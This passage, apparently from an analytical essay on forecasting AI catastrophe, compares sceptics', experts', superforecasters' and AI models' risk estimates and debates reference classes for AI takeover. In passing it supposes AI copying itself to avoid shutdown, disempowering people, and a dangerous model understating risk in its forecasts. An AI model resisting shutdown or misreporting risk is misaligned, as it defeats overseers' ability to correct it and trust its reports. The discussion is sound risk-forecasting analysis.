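| The tournament's superforecasters raise their median for extinction to 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
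| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

One of the best cruxes for bringing the sides together was the first, which asked whether testers, possibly the organisation now called METR, would find dangerous behaviour in AI systems by 2030. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or about 5%. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned participants would worry slightly less if testers found none by that date.

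Progress in AI's abilities was generally a weak crux. Since the study, AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, which neither group thought likely by 2030. But by their own forecasts, such results should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. Faster economic growth in the United States would not have changed the estimate of the median member of either group.

Each side's strongest crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimates tenfold if superforecasters became more worried, but would ignore safety researchers who changed their minds. This could be sensible, since trusted colleagues who change their minds have probably learned something. It also means that the two sides disagreed about who the best judges were.

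The cruxes were bound to be weak for the sceptics. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates a person expects to hold later, weighted by their probabilities. If q is the chance of later moving to 1% or above, someone now at 0.1% must satisfy

q × 1% ≤ 0.1%

so q can be at most 10%. The same arithmetic applies to anyone with a very low estimate, however open-minded they are.

### A thousand years and two outlooks

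The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and very low human well-being. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

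So a large part of the dispute may be about when AI becomes dangerous. The evidence for this is limited, because the thousand-year question changed the outcomes as well as the period. Participants also forecast the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 1% and 32%, much closer in relative terms than on existential catastrophe by the same date. Nobody has a forecasting record over a thousand years, and people who know very little about a question may choose numbers well away from 0 and 100%. In 1997 Tetlock's two groups differed considerably on nuclear use within ten years but gave nearly the same answer for a century.

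A difference in outlook remained. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct, as humans did to many large mammals when they reached new continents. The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. One reader suggested that this came from their position and not from a general habit, since anyone who predicts a break with precedent needs an argument for it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Knowing whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects, and how accurate its forecasts on them are, would help settle this.

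The 20% and 0.12% medians are a poor measure of how much informed people disagree, because the organisers selected participants for their opposed views. The medians differ by a factor of about 170. In the 2022 tournament, which did not select people for their views on AI, the factor for extinction was eight, though the definitions differed. People with strong opinions may also be harder to persuade, so a group of moderates might have converged more. But selection does not explain the failure to find a strong crux, since people who disagree this much should have had the most to gain from one.

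The study's design is also misleading about who disagrees with whom. Everyone in the concerned group was a domain expert and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so the study cannot separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of profession or prior belief. Samotsvety's members, who had strong forecasting records, gave answers much closer to the concerned group's.

### Conditional trees and the value of information

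The institute also looked for better cruxes by interviewing people one at a time. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewers asked 21 specialists and three superforecasters to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then to name plausible earlier events that would change their estimate. An interviewee might name an event by 2030, then say what to watch for by 2050 if it had happened and what to watch for if it had not. The answers form a branching tree of conditional forecasts. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions that could be scored.

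They ranked these questions by their value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty. Let p be the person's current estimate of the risk, c the chance that the crux event happens, and p₁ and p₀ the estimates they would give if it did or did not happen. Then

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

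H measures uncertainty. It is highest at 50% and falls to zero when someone is sure. A person might put the risk at 20% and see a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. They would raise their estimate of the risk to 28% if that happened and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. With logarithms to base 10, their uncertainty is 0.217 now and would average about 0.213 after they learned the answer. Resolving this crux is therefore worth about 2% as much to them as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Even a shocking event has little value of information if the person thinks it almost impossible, because they don't expect to learn much from waiting for it.

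Seven superforecasters and one forecaster with a comparable record supplied these estimates. The researchers then compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions for 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. Among those for 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative on average, but that difference could have been due to chance.

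The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. Another question, whether AI systems would take away many people's access to money, votes or movement, scored 3.6%. A "yes" to either would mean that a disaster had already happened. A question about revenue from AI scored 1.7% and would be a much less harmful way to learn.

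The rankings come from only eight sceptics making quick and difficult forecasts. A question that would be informative to them might not be informative to anyone else. The specialists put more weight on whether researchers had succeeded in making AI safe, much as the concerned group did in the adversarial collaboration.

A good crux could still serve as a partial record before any catastrophe. On the question of whether testers will find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, a "yes" by 2030 would favour the concerned group's 25% over the sceptics' 1% by 25 to one. A "no" would favour the sceptics by

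(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.25) = 1.32

or 32%. Either answer would say far more about which group understands AI than eight years without a catastrophe, which would favour the 2022 tournament's superforecasters by only a third of one per cent.

But it would mostly test each group's view of what AI will be able to do by 2030, not of whether that leads to catastrophe. Forecasters also have to change their estimates as they said they would, which did not seem to happen in the biosecurity surveys. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking this when the questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much being right about 2030 should increase trust in the winning group's estimate for 2100.

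### Choosing which forecasters to trust

Samotsvety quotes Alexander's verdict that, on whom to trust, "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'". Following that advice in 2022 would have meant accepting a 25% chance of AI takeover, but a few months later Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of catastrophe. Even allowing for the different questions, the two groups' estimates differ several-fold, and no published score shows which group is better at this kind of question.

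Lifland considered more than track records. He gave the most weight to individuals such as Carlsmith who, in his opinion, had excellent judgment and had spent a lot of time on AI risk. He ranked Samotsvety second and superforecasters third, though he admitted he might be biased towards Samotsvety, his own group. Time spent on the subject is reasonable to consider, but ranking people by their apparent good judgment relies on the subjective impressions that track records were meant to replace.

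One reader of the institute's summary argued that a complicated argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. This would be a strong objection to the case for high AI risk if all such people had rejected it. Samotsvety's forecasters did not reject it, although some were already active in effective altruism.

Averaging the two groups' estimates still requires choosing a method. The plain average of 25% and 1% is 13%, while the geometric mean of the odds, Samotsvety's own method, gives about 5.5%. A government could reasonably prefer to see both groups' estimates with their reasons, and to ask whether its decision depends on which is right. Several of the sceptics thought that even a 1% risk was high. One argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. That may be true of cheap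 precautions, but it is much harder to defend for a costly halt to AI development.

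## Catastrophe forecasts in 2026 by experts and by AI systems

The 2022 tournament and the disputes of 2023 came before most of the recent progress in AI. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel of experts about catastrophe. It then put similar questions to AI systems, some of which now forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters.

### The expert panel in mid-2026

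The newest human forecasts come from the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe directly, assuming either slow or rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians. The figures that assume neither scenario come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

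| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about 12 times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

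The figures also hint at how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities and w were the chance of rapid progress, a consistent forecaster's answers would satisfy

overall risk = w × risk if rapid + (1 − w) × risk if slow

This gives w = 37.5% for 2100 and 25% for 2050. The estimate is crude, because progress could fall between the two scenarios and the formula doesn't have to hold for medians. The experts answered before AI solved a Millennium Problem and before several forecasting groups moved their dates forward. By the experts' own figures, becoming certain of rapid progress should double their estimate for 2100.

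In 2022 the AI experts had given 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same three dates. The figure for 2030 has hardly moved and the other two have more than halved, even though AI has improved faster than almost everyone expected. The panels are too different for this to show that experts have become less worried. Only about 30 AI specialists forecast AI risk in 2022, many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, and the participants had spent months debating the subject. LEAP is much broader, with 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks. To find out whether experts are changing their minds, researchers would have to ask the same people again.

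The definition of a catastrophe can affect a forecast even more than the choice of panel. The University of Queensland (2026) reported on a survey in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. Those estimates are more than 30 times LEAP's 0.3% by 2030, but $100 billion in financial losses, a million deaths, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights was each enough to count as a catastrophe in the survey.

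### Smaller disasters as a direct record

LEAP also asked for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. They most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

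Events of this size could give forecasters a direct record on harm from AI, because they are likely enough to happen while the forecasters are still around to learn from them. This question alone would add little to that record, because it has a single answer and the two groups' forecasts are close. Superforecasters put the chance of an event at 70% and experts put it at 62%, so an event would only slightly favour the superforecasters, and 24 years without one would only slightly favour the experts. A useful record would need dozens of questions about different kinds of accident and different levels of harm.

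Some of LEAP's other questions will resolve sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The experts expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, they expected $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released, so a forecaster who had expected governments to act soon was arguably right but gets no credit for it on this question.

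Even a long record on small disasters might not carry over to large ones. A catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many people as the smaller event's threshold of 50 deaths, yet LEAP's experts consider it only 31 times less likely by 2050. (The comparison is rough because the smaller event can also qualify through damage alone.) Presumably many of them see a catastrophe as a different kind of event, such as a loss of control over AI, rather than a very bad infrastructure failure. In that case, someone could be very good at forecasting infrastructure failures and still know little about catastrophe.

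### What "parity with superforecasters" means

AI forecasters provide a second test of whether track records carry over, since they now have scores on thousands of ordinary questions and will also estimate the risk of catastrophe. The main source of scores is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with 500 questions in each round. Software generates half of the questions from data series such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model.

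By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

The comparison is indirect. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered other questions later, so ForecastBench has to correct for difficulty. On questions from prediction markets, it does this by subtracting the market's own error:

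adjusted score = (p − o)² − (m − o)²

Here p and o are the forecast and the outcome, as in the Brier score, and m is the market price on the day the forecasts were due. A negative average means that the forecaster beat the market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated these scores as of 11 August. The superforecasters averaged −0.0173 (95% range −0.035 to −0.002), on only 57 resolved market questions, and Cassi's system averaged −0.0220 (−0.040 to −0.006). The two ranges largely overlap.

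The institute's own test comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The data therefore give no reason to think that the two differ, though with few enough questions even a mediocre forecaster would be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster. The institute says that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming the superforecasters. It also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

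Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake, thinks even parity is an overstatement. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teamwork and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. It also objects that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, need good data more than judgment.

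The company had already objected to how the institute presents its results. In February 2026 the institute wrote on its blog that superforecasters were the most "bullish" group on AI forecasting, because their median date for AI beating the superforecasters' score was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the blog left out a caveat from the full report, that many forecasters doubted this would mean much. One had remarked that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. The complaint about the summary is fair, but AI had roughly matched the superforecasters' score by the middle of 2026, so even the bullish forecast may prove too late.

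The most serious objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price from ten days before the deadline. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than submitting the price unchanged would have done, and that none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and didn't clearly beat them on this strict test either. ForecastBench's own baseline models score 68.1 on its index with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Those models lack the tools of the best systems, so the drop may be much smaller for Cassi's. But systems forecasting an AI catastrophe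 have no market price worth starting from, only published opinions.

Other contests also suggest that AI has caught up on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026, which could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the superforecaster de Neufville (2026), who a year earlier had written that AI could not compete with the best people, says he now thinks it is close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the evidence is public. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to everyone. AI did less well in a *Financial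 Times* test on American interest rates. According to Good Judgment, the AI system relied heavily on the market and only matched it, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. Each week, every model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

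The dashboard uses the four eligible models that score highest on Epoch AI's index of general ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. The table compares the dashboard's figures from 10 September with those of LEAP's experts.

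| | AI models, 10 September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The four models' forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was far below them. The median is sensitive to which models are included. If a new model that answered like Opus 5 replaced one of the middle two, the median would fall from 6% to between 3% and 4.5% without any change in the risk.

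AIRO also measures how the forecast risk depends on AI progress. Each model forecasts the top score on Epoch AI's index six months ahead, and the median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumes the score will land at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level it gives a one in four chance of being exceeded. On that assumption, the forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. LEAP's experts raised their 2030 figure far more between slow and rapid progress, but those two scenarios differ much more than six months of mildly surprising progress differs from what the models expected.

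The factor of 1.42 is probably the least reliable number on the dashboard. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and didn't seem to fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and were preparing a new test. AI forecasters, like human ones, have also tended to underestimate AI progress, so a score that is surprisingly high by their forecasts may not be very surprising.

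### What a record on short questions adds

The institute says that the ForecastBench results give "some basis" for believing that AI forecasting may now be the best available, and it describes automated forecasts as a supplement to asking people. This claim needs care because the system that came closest to the superforecasters in July was Cassi's specialised one, not one of the four models on the dashboard. Alexander puts general models about six months behind the specialised systems.

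A larger problem is that forecasters with similar records on short-term questions have given very different estimates of the risk. In 2022 the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, about a sixth of what the AI models gave in September 2026. Four years of news may explain part of this gap, but it can't explain the fivefold difference between the 2050 estimates from Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which answered at the same time.

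AI could make it easier to test forecasts of very small probabilities, which takes far more questions than people can research without tiring. Suppose a model gave a 0.47% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events. If it was well calibrated, about five would happen. If the true chance was ten times lower, most likely none would. Such a test would show whether a model can handle small probabilities for ordinary rare events, such as a bank failure or a freak storm, but not for AI catastrophe.

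The models may also be repeating estimates that people have already published. Their 6% for 2050 and 12.3% for 2100 are close to the AI experts' 5% and 12% from 2022, which are available online. The match could be a coincidence, and LEAP's lower figures were online too. But if the models did take their estimates from the experts, the dashboard looks like independent support for the experts' opinion but adds nothing to it.

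Models without web access provide more direct evidence of this. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models on 6 November how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, their median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

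Agreement among models is worth little if they share the same errors. If each forecast has an error of variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error of variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging four forecasts removes three quarters of the variance if the forecasters are independent, but only 15% if their correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, asking 241 models instead of four would remove only 20%. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI risk, but it is probably high among models trained on much the same text by companies using similar methods.

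It is also odd to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models on the dashboard, and both companies have a commercial interest in the answer and control the training that shapes it. A model with dangerous aims would have a reason to understate the risk. But AI systems might also have information about themselves that people don't. Kauk notes that models can to some extent predict which questions they will get right, and that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates of the risk. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Growing self-knowledge could explain this, but so could differences in training. One way to find out would be to train a model on text without any published estimates of AI risk and see whether it still gives about 10%.

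## Is AI too unlike other fields for past records to count?

Neither people nor AI systems have a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so anyone who trusts their estimates is relying on their success at something else. The argument that this is a mistake has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasting skill depends on base rates and feedback.
2. AI that matches or exceeds humans has no precedent, so forecasters have neither base rates nor feedback to work with.
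3. Forecasting skill therefore doesn't apply, and a good record in another field is no reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk from AI.

People usually direct this argument at superforecasters. But if it is sound, it also counts against people who have forecast AI benchmark scores well, since a benchmark score is very different from a catastrophe.

### Base rates, feedback and general habits

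Feedback does seem to improve forecasts. Infectious disease modellers improved in 2020 once they saw how their earlier forecasts had turned out, though slower growth in cases also helped. Todd says his AI forecasts improved after the first ones failed.

Questions about the distant future allow few rounds of predicting, checking and improving. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, also raises a more troubling worry, that short-term questions may teach forecasters habits that hurt their long-term forecasts. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next few months but may be bad advice for the next few decades. A forecaster who has picked up the habit without noticing won't know when to drop it. Sempere is a practising forecaster and a member of Samotsvety.

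Feedback can also mislead when disasters are rare. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe. If that is the chance each year, the catastrophe takes 50 years to arrive on average. Until it does, people who say 0% have a better record than people who say 2%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a ten-year tournament would usually give the better score to forecasters who said 0%. Their advantage is tiny on any one question, but it adds up if they underestimate rare risks on hundreds of them.

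Still, forecasting skill depends on more than base rates and feedback. The people who forecast the spread of nuclear weapons in 1988 and 1997 waited years for any results, yet the specialists among them were far better than chance at forecasting 25 years ahead. The superforecasters' advantage on textbook probability problems did not depend on knowledge of world affairs. Someone who avoids overconfidence and notices when a conclusion suits them ought to do a little better on any subject.

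Such habits can't supply knowledge. A forecaster who knows they understand nothing about AI can avoid absurd confidence but can't do much more. Even calibration may not carry over completely, since Metaculus forecasters who guessed too high about AI often did so by a wide margin.

A general habit of self-doubt does have one definite consequence. Let p be the risk according to a forecaster's usual methods, m the chance that those methods fail for AI, and q the risk if they do fail. The overall estimate should be

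P = (1 − m) × p + m × q

Suppose a superforecaster's usual methods put the risk at 0.1%, but she sees a one in five chance that those methods fail for AI, in which case she would put the risk at 5%. Her overall estimate is then 1.08%, more than ten times the original. Someone who starts at 90% and makes the same two assumptions would come down to 73%. So forecasters who take the dissimilarity argument seriously should give less extreme estimates. The 5% is the weakest part of the calculation, because it is a guess about a situation in which the forecaster's methods don't work.

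### Whether AI is an anomaly

One explanation for the "forecasting anomaly" that Alexander describes is that forecasting AI takes more specialist knowledge than forecasting geopolitics. Most educated people have learned a passable amount about elections and wars from years of following the news, but few know how companies train AI systems. Chess is at the far end of the scale, because anyone who wanted to predict which move will win would ask a grandmaster rather than a superforecaster. The specialists' lead on nuclear proliferation, and the AI experts' smaller errors on benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, suggest that AI progress is some way towards the chess end.

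But a lack of specialist knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The AI researchers who expected famous open problems to remain unsolved for decades were specialists, and AI forecasters have also underestimated progress, even with access to an enormous amount of writing about AI.

Alexander reports that some experts see no anomaly to explain. One reason to agree is that the misses are far from independent. Many came from expecting the faster pace of 2024 to fade, which is closer to one mistake than to dozens. If the usual techniques had stopped working, one would also expect large errors in both directions, but most of the mistaken forecasts of AI's abilities were too low. A forecaster can correct a steady bias, but may overshoot if progress slows.

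The forecasts for 2025 are the best evidence on this side, since the median forecaster came close on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* names two of the top finishers among the 421 forecasters. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster in general contests, came 14th. Two people prove very little, but a general forecasting record evidently wasn't a disadvantage.

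Whether AI kills a tenth of humanity also depends on much more than its abilities, including whether companies release dangerous systems, whether armies let them make decisions, whether rival governments can cooperate, and how people respond to the first serious attack. Good Judgment's superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about whether the damage would grow into a permanent loss of control, which is in large part a question about human institutions. Knowing how to build a language model helps little in answering it, and generalists have far more scored forecasts on such questions.

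This reply is good but has limits. Nobody has shown that generalists beat specialists at political forecasting by as much as the generalists' reputation suggests. Forecasters also learned how governments handle crises from cases in which the other side was human. If AI could out-plan a government, the political part of the forecast would have no precedent either. The reply is therefore stronger for catastrophes in which people misuse AI or make mistakes with it than for those in which AI acts against everyone.

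### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the outside view

The claim that AI has no precedent is a claim about reference classes, and people have argued over it for two decades. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished between forecasting from the inside view, by studying the case at hand with its plans and obstacles, and forecasting from the outside view, by ignoring most of those details and looking at how similar cases turned out.

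For everyday tasks, the outside view is much more accurate. In one experiment, people who wrote detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished.

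In October 2005, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI, disagreed on a mailing list about how far this lesson extends. Hanson (2005) had opened the thread, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, with a passage from a review by Tetlock and Mellers. Yudkowsky (2005) argued that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because the method needs many past cases that are nearly interchangeable with the new one. He argued that anything looser is an analogy, and that people tend to choose their analogies after they have decided on the answer.

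Hanson replied that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, because the inside view is so often bad. Simple linear models, for example, beat sophisticated human intuition even though the world isn't linear. He also proposed a reference class for events without one. It would include every case in which someone predicted an event and said nothing else was like it, and he would count how often the event happened and how long it took. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson had not used predictions by people whose names end in N instead, and said Hanson had a fair idea of what he would find before he chose his class.

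Hanson's proposal is clever because it would test the excuse people give for ignoring past cases. But whoever did the counting would have to set the rules before looking at the outcomes. Scorers disagreed widely about Ray Kurzweil's predictions, even though they had an agreed list of them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008, in a long debate that later became a book. Hanson's main reference class was now the history of growth. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* describes the past as a series of abrupt jumps between economic eras, with each era growing much faster than the last. The table gives his figures as Yudkowsky later quoted them, with the size of each jump.

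| What grew | Doubling time | Times faster than the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Population of human hunters | 230,000 years | 148 |
| Farming population | 860 years | 267 |
| Industrial economy | 15 years | 57 |

Hanson inferred that the economy might double every week or two in the next era. Dividing 15 years by the three factors in the table gives a longer doubling time, from about three weeks to three months, so people who accept this class can still extrapolate from it differently. They can also disagree about what belongs in it. A reader of Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008) objected that there had been many more than four such shifts, including the evolution of multicellular life, and that the internet might be the latest.

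Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) coined the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side compares the same event to a different class of past cases. A contributor to the web forum LessWrong had classed the belief that superhuman AI will arrive with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have a success rate of 0%. Hanson compared its arrival to the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if forced to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, where anyone who expected things to carry on as before would have been badly wrong. Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that the class that matches the outcome was obviously the right one. He preferred to reason about causes and to make only weak, vague predictions.

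Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thinks the two approaches differ in degree. Outside views use surface features that everyone recognises, while inside views use longer chains of reasoning about hidden ones. He asked Yudkowsky to look at how well other people had done with abstractions like "intelligence" and "self-improving".

Judged by forecasts about AI, neither Hanson's method nor Yudkowsky's looks good. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Several groups of forecasters now expect it within a few years, though it has not arrived. Sempere notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which relied heavily on reasoning about causes, failed to predict the rise of language models. He suspects that in AI the right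 hypothesis is often one nobody has considered, in which case neither superforecasters nor specialists can find the right answer by carefully weighing the hypotheses they have.

Political forecasters can nearly always choose among several reference classes too, as with Greece's possible exit from the euro, and their scores show that this freedom doesn't ruin their forecasts. This also weakens Yudkowsky's objection. Good forecasters somehow choose well or combine classes sensibly. However, they had hundreds of resolved questions to learn from, and nobody has had that for AI catastrophe.

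### What people mean by "outside view"

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021), later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wanted to drop the term “outside view” altogether. He started from someone's remark that people have to use the outside view to understand AI take-off because nobody has seen one. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the method would work far better if there had been many take-offs.

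The term "outside view" originally meant forecasting from a reference class. Kokotajlo found people also using it for extending trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He put one well-known model of AI timelines on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he complained that in the rest, people relied on the scientific reputation of reference-class forecasting while doing something else.

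One reviewer thought the distinction was useful but the proposed ban was far too strong, since people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism" and we still use them. The reviewer would settle for asking people what they mean. Kokotajlo called that suggestion very sensible but stood by the ban. Another reader thought the two lists reflected a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms.

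People use "outside view" to mean both starting from a count of similar cases and feeling that human extinction is too strange to happen. Tetlock's tournaments give some support to the first and none to the second. When a superforecaster says that the outside view makes AI catastrophe very unlikely, how much their track record supports that claim depends on which of the two they used.

### Three reference classes for one catastrophe

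Suppose a forecaster wants a starting estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity this century. One option is to treat AI as a new technology. Another is to treat the warning about AI as one more prediction of doom. It is also possible to treat AI as a more intelligent species that moves into the territory of a less intelligent one. The counts in the table are invented, since anyone who compiled real ones would have to make dozens of debatable choices. The starting odds use a standard rule for small samples,

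(disasters + 1) / (cases + 2)

which stops a class with no disasters from giving a risk of exactly zero.

| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major new technologies | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Predictions of doom | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Species that met a more intelligent rival | 10 | 6 | 58% |

The highest figure is almost 600 times the lowest. Each reference class is defensible, but each has an obvious flaw. No earlier technology could make its own plans, most people who predicted doom had little or no evidence, and no species ever designed and tested its rival before deciding whether to switch it on.

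A forecaster could give every class some weight. With weight w on the species class and the rest on new technologies, the estimate is

w × 58% + (1 − w) × 1%

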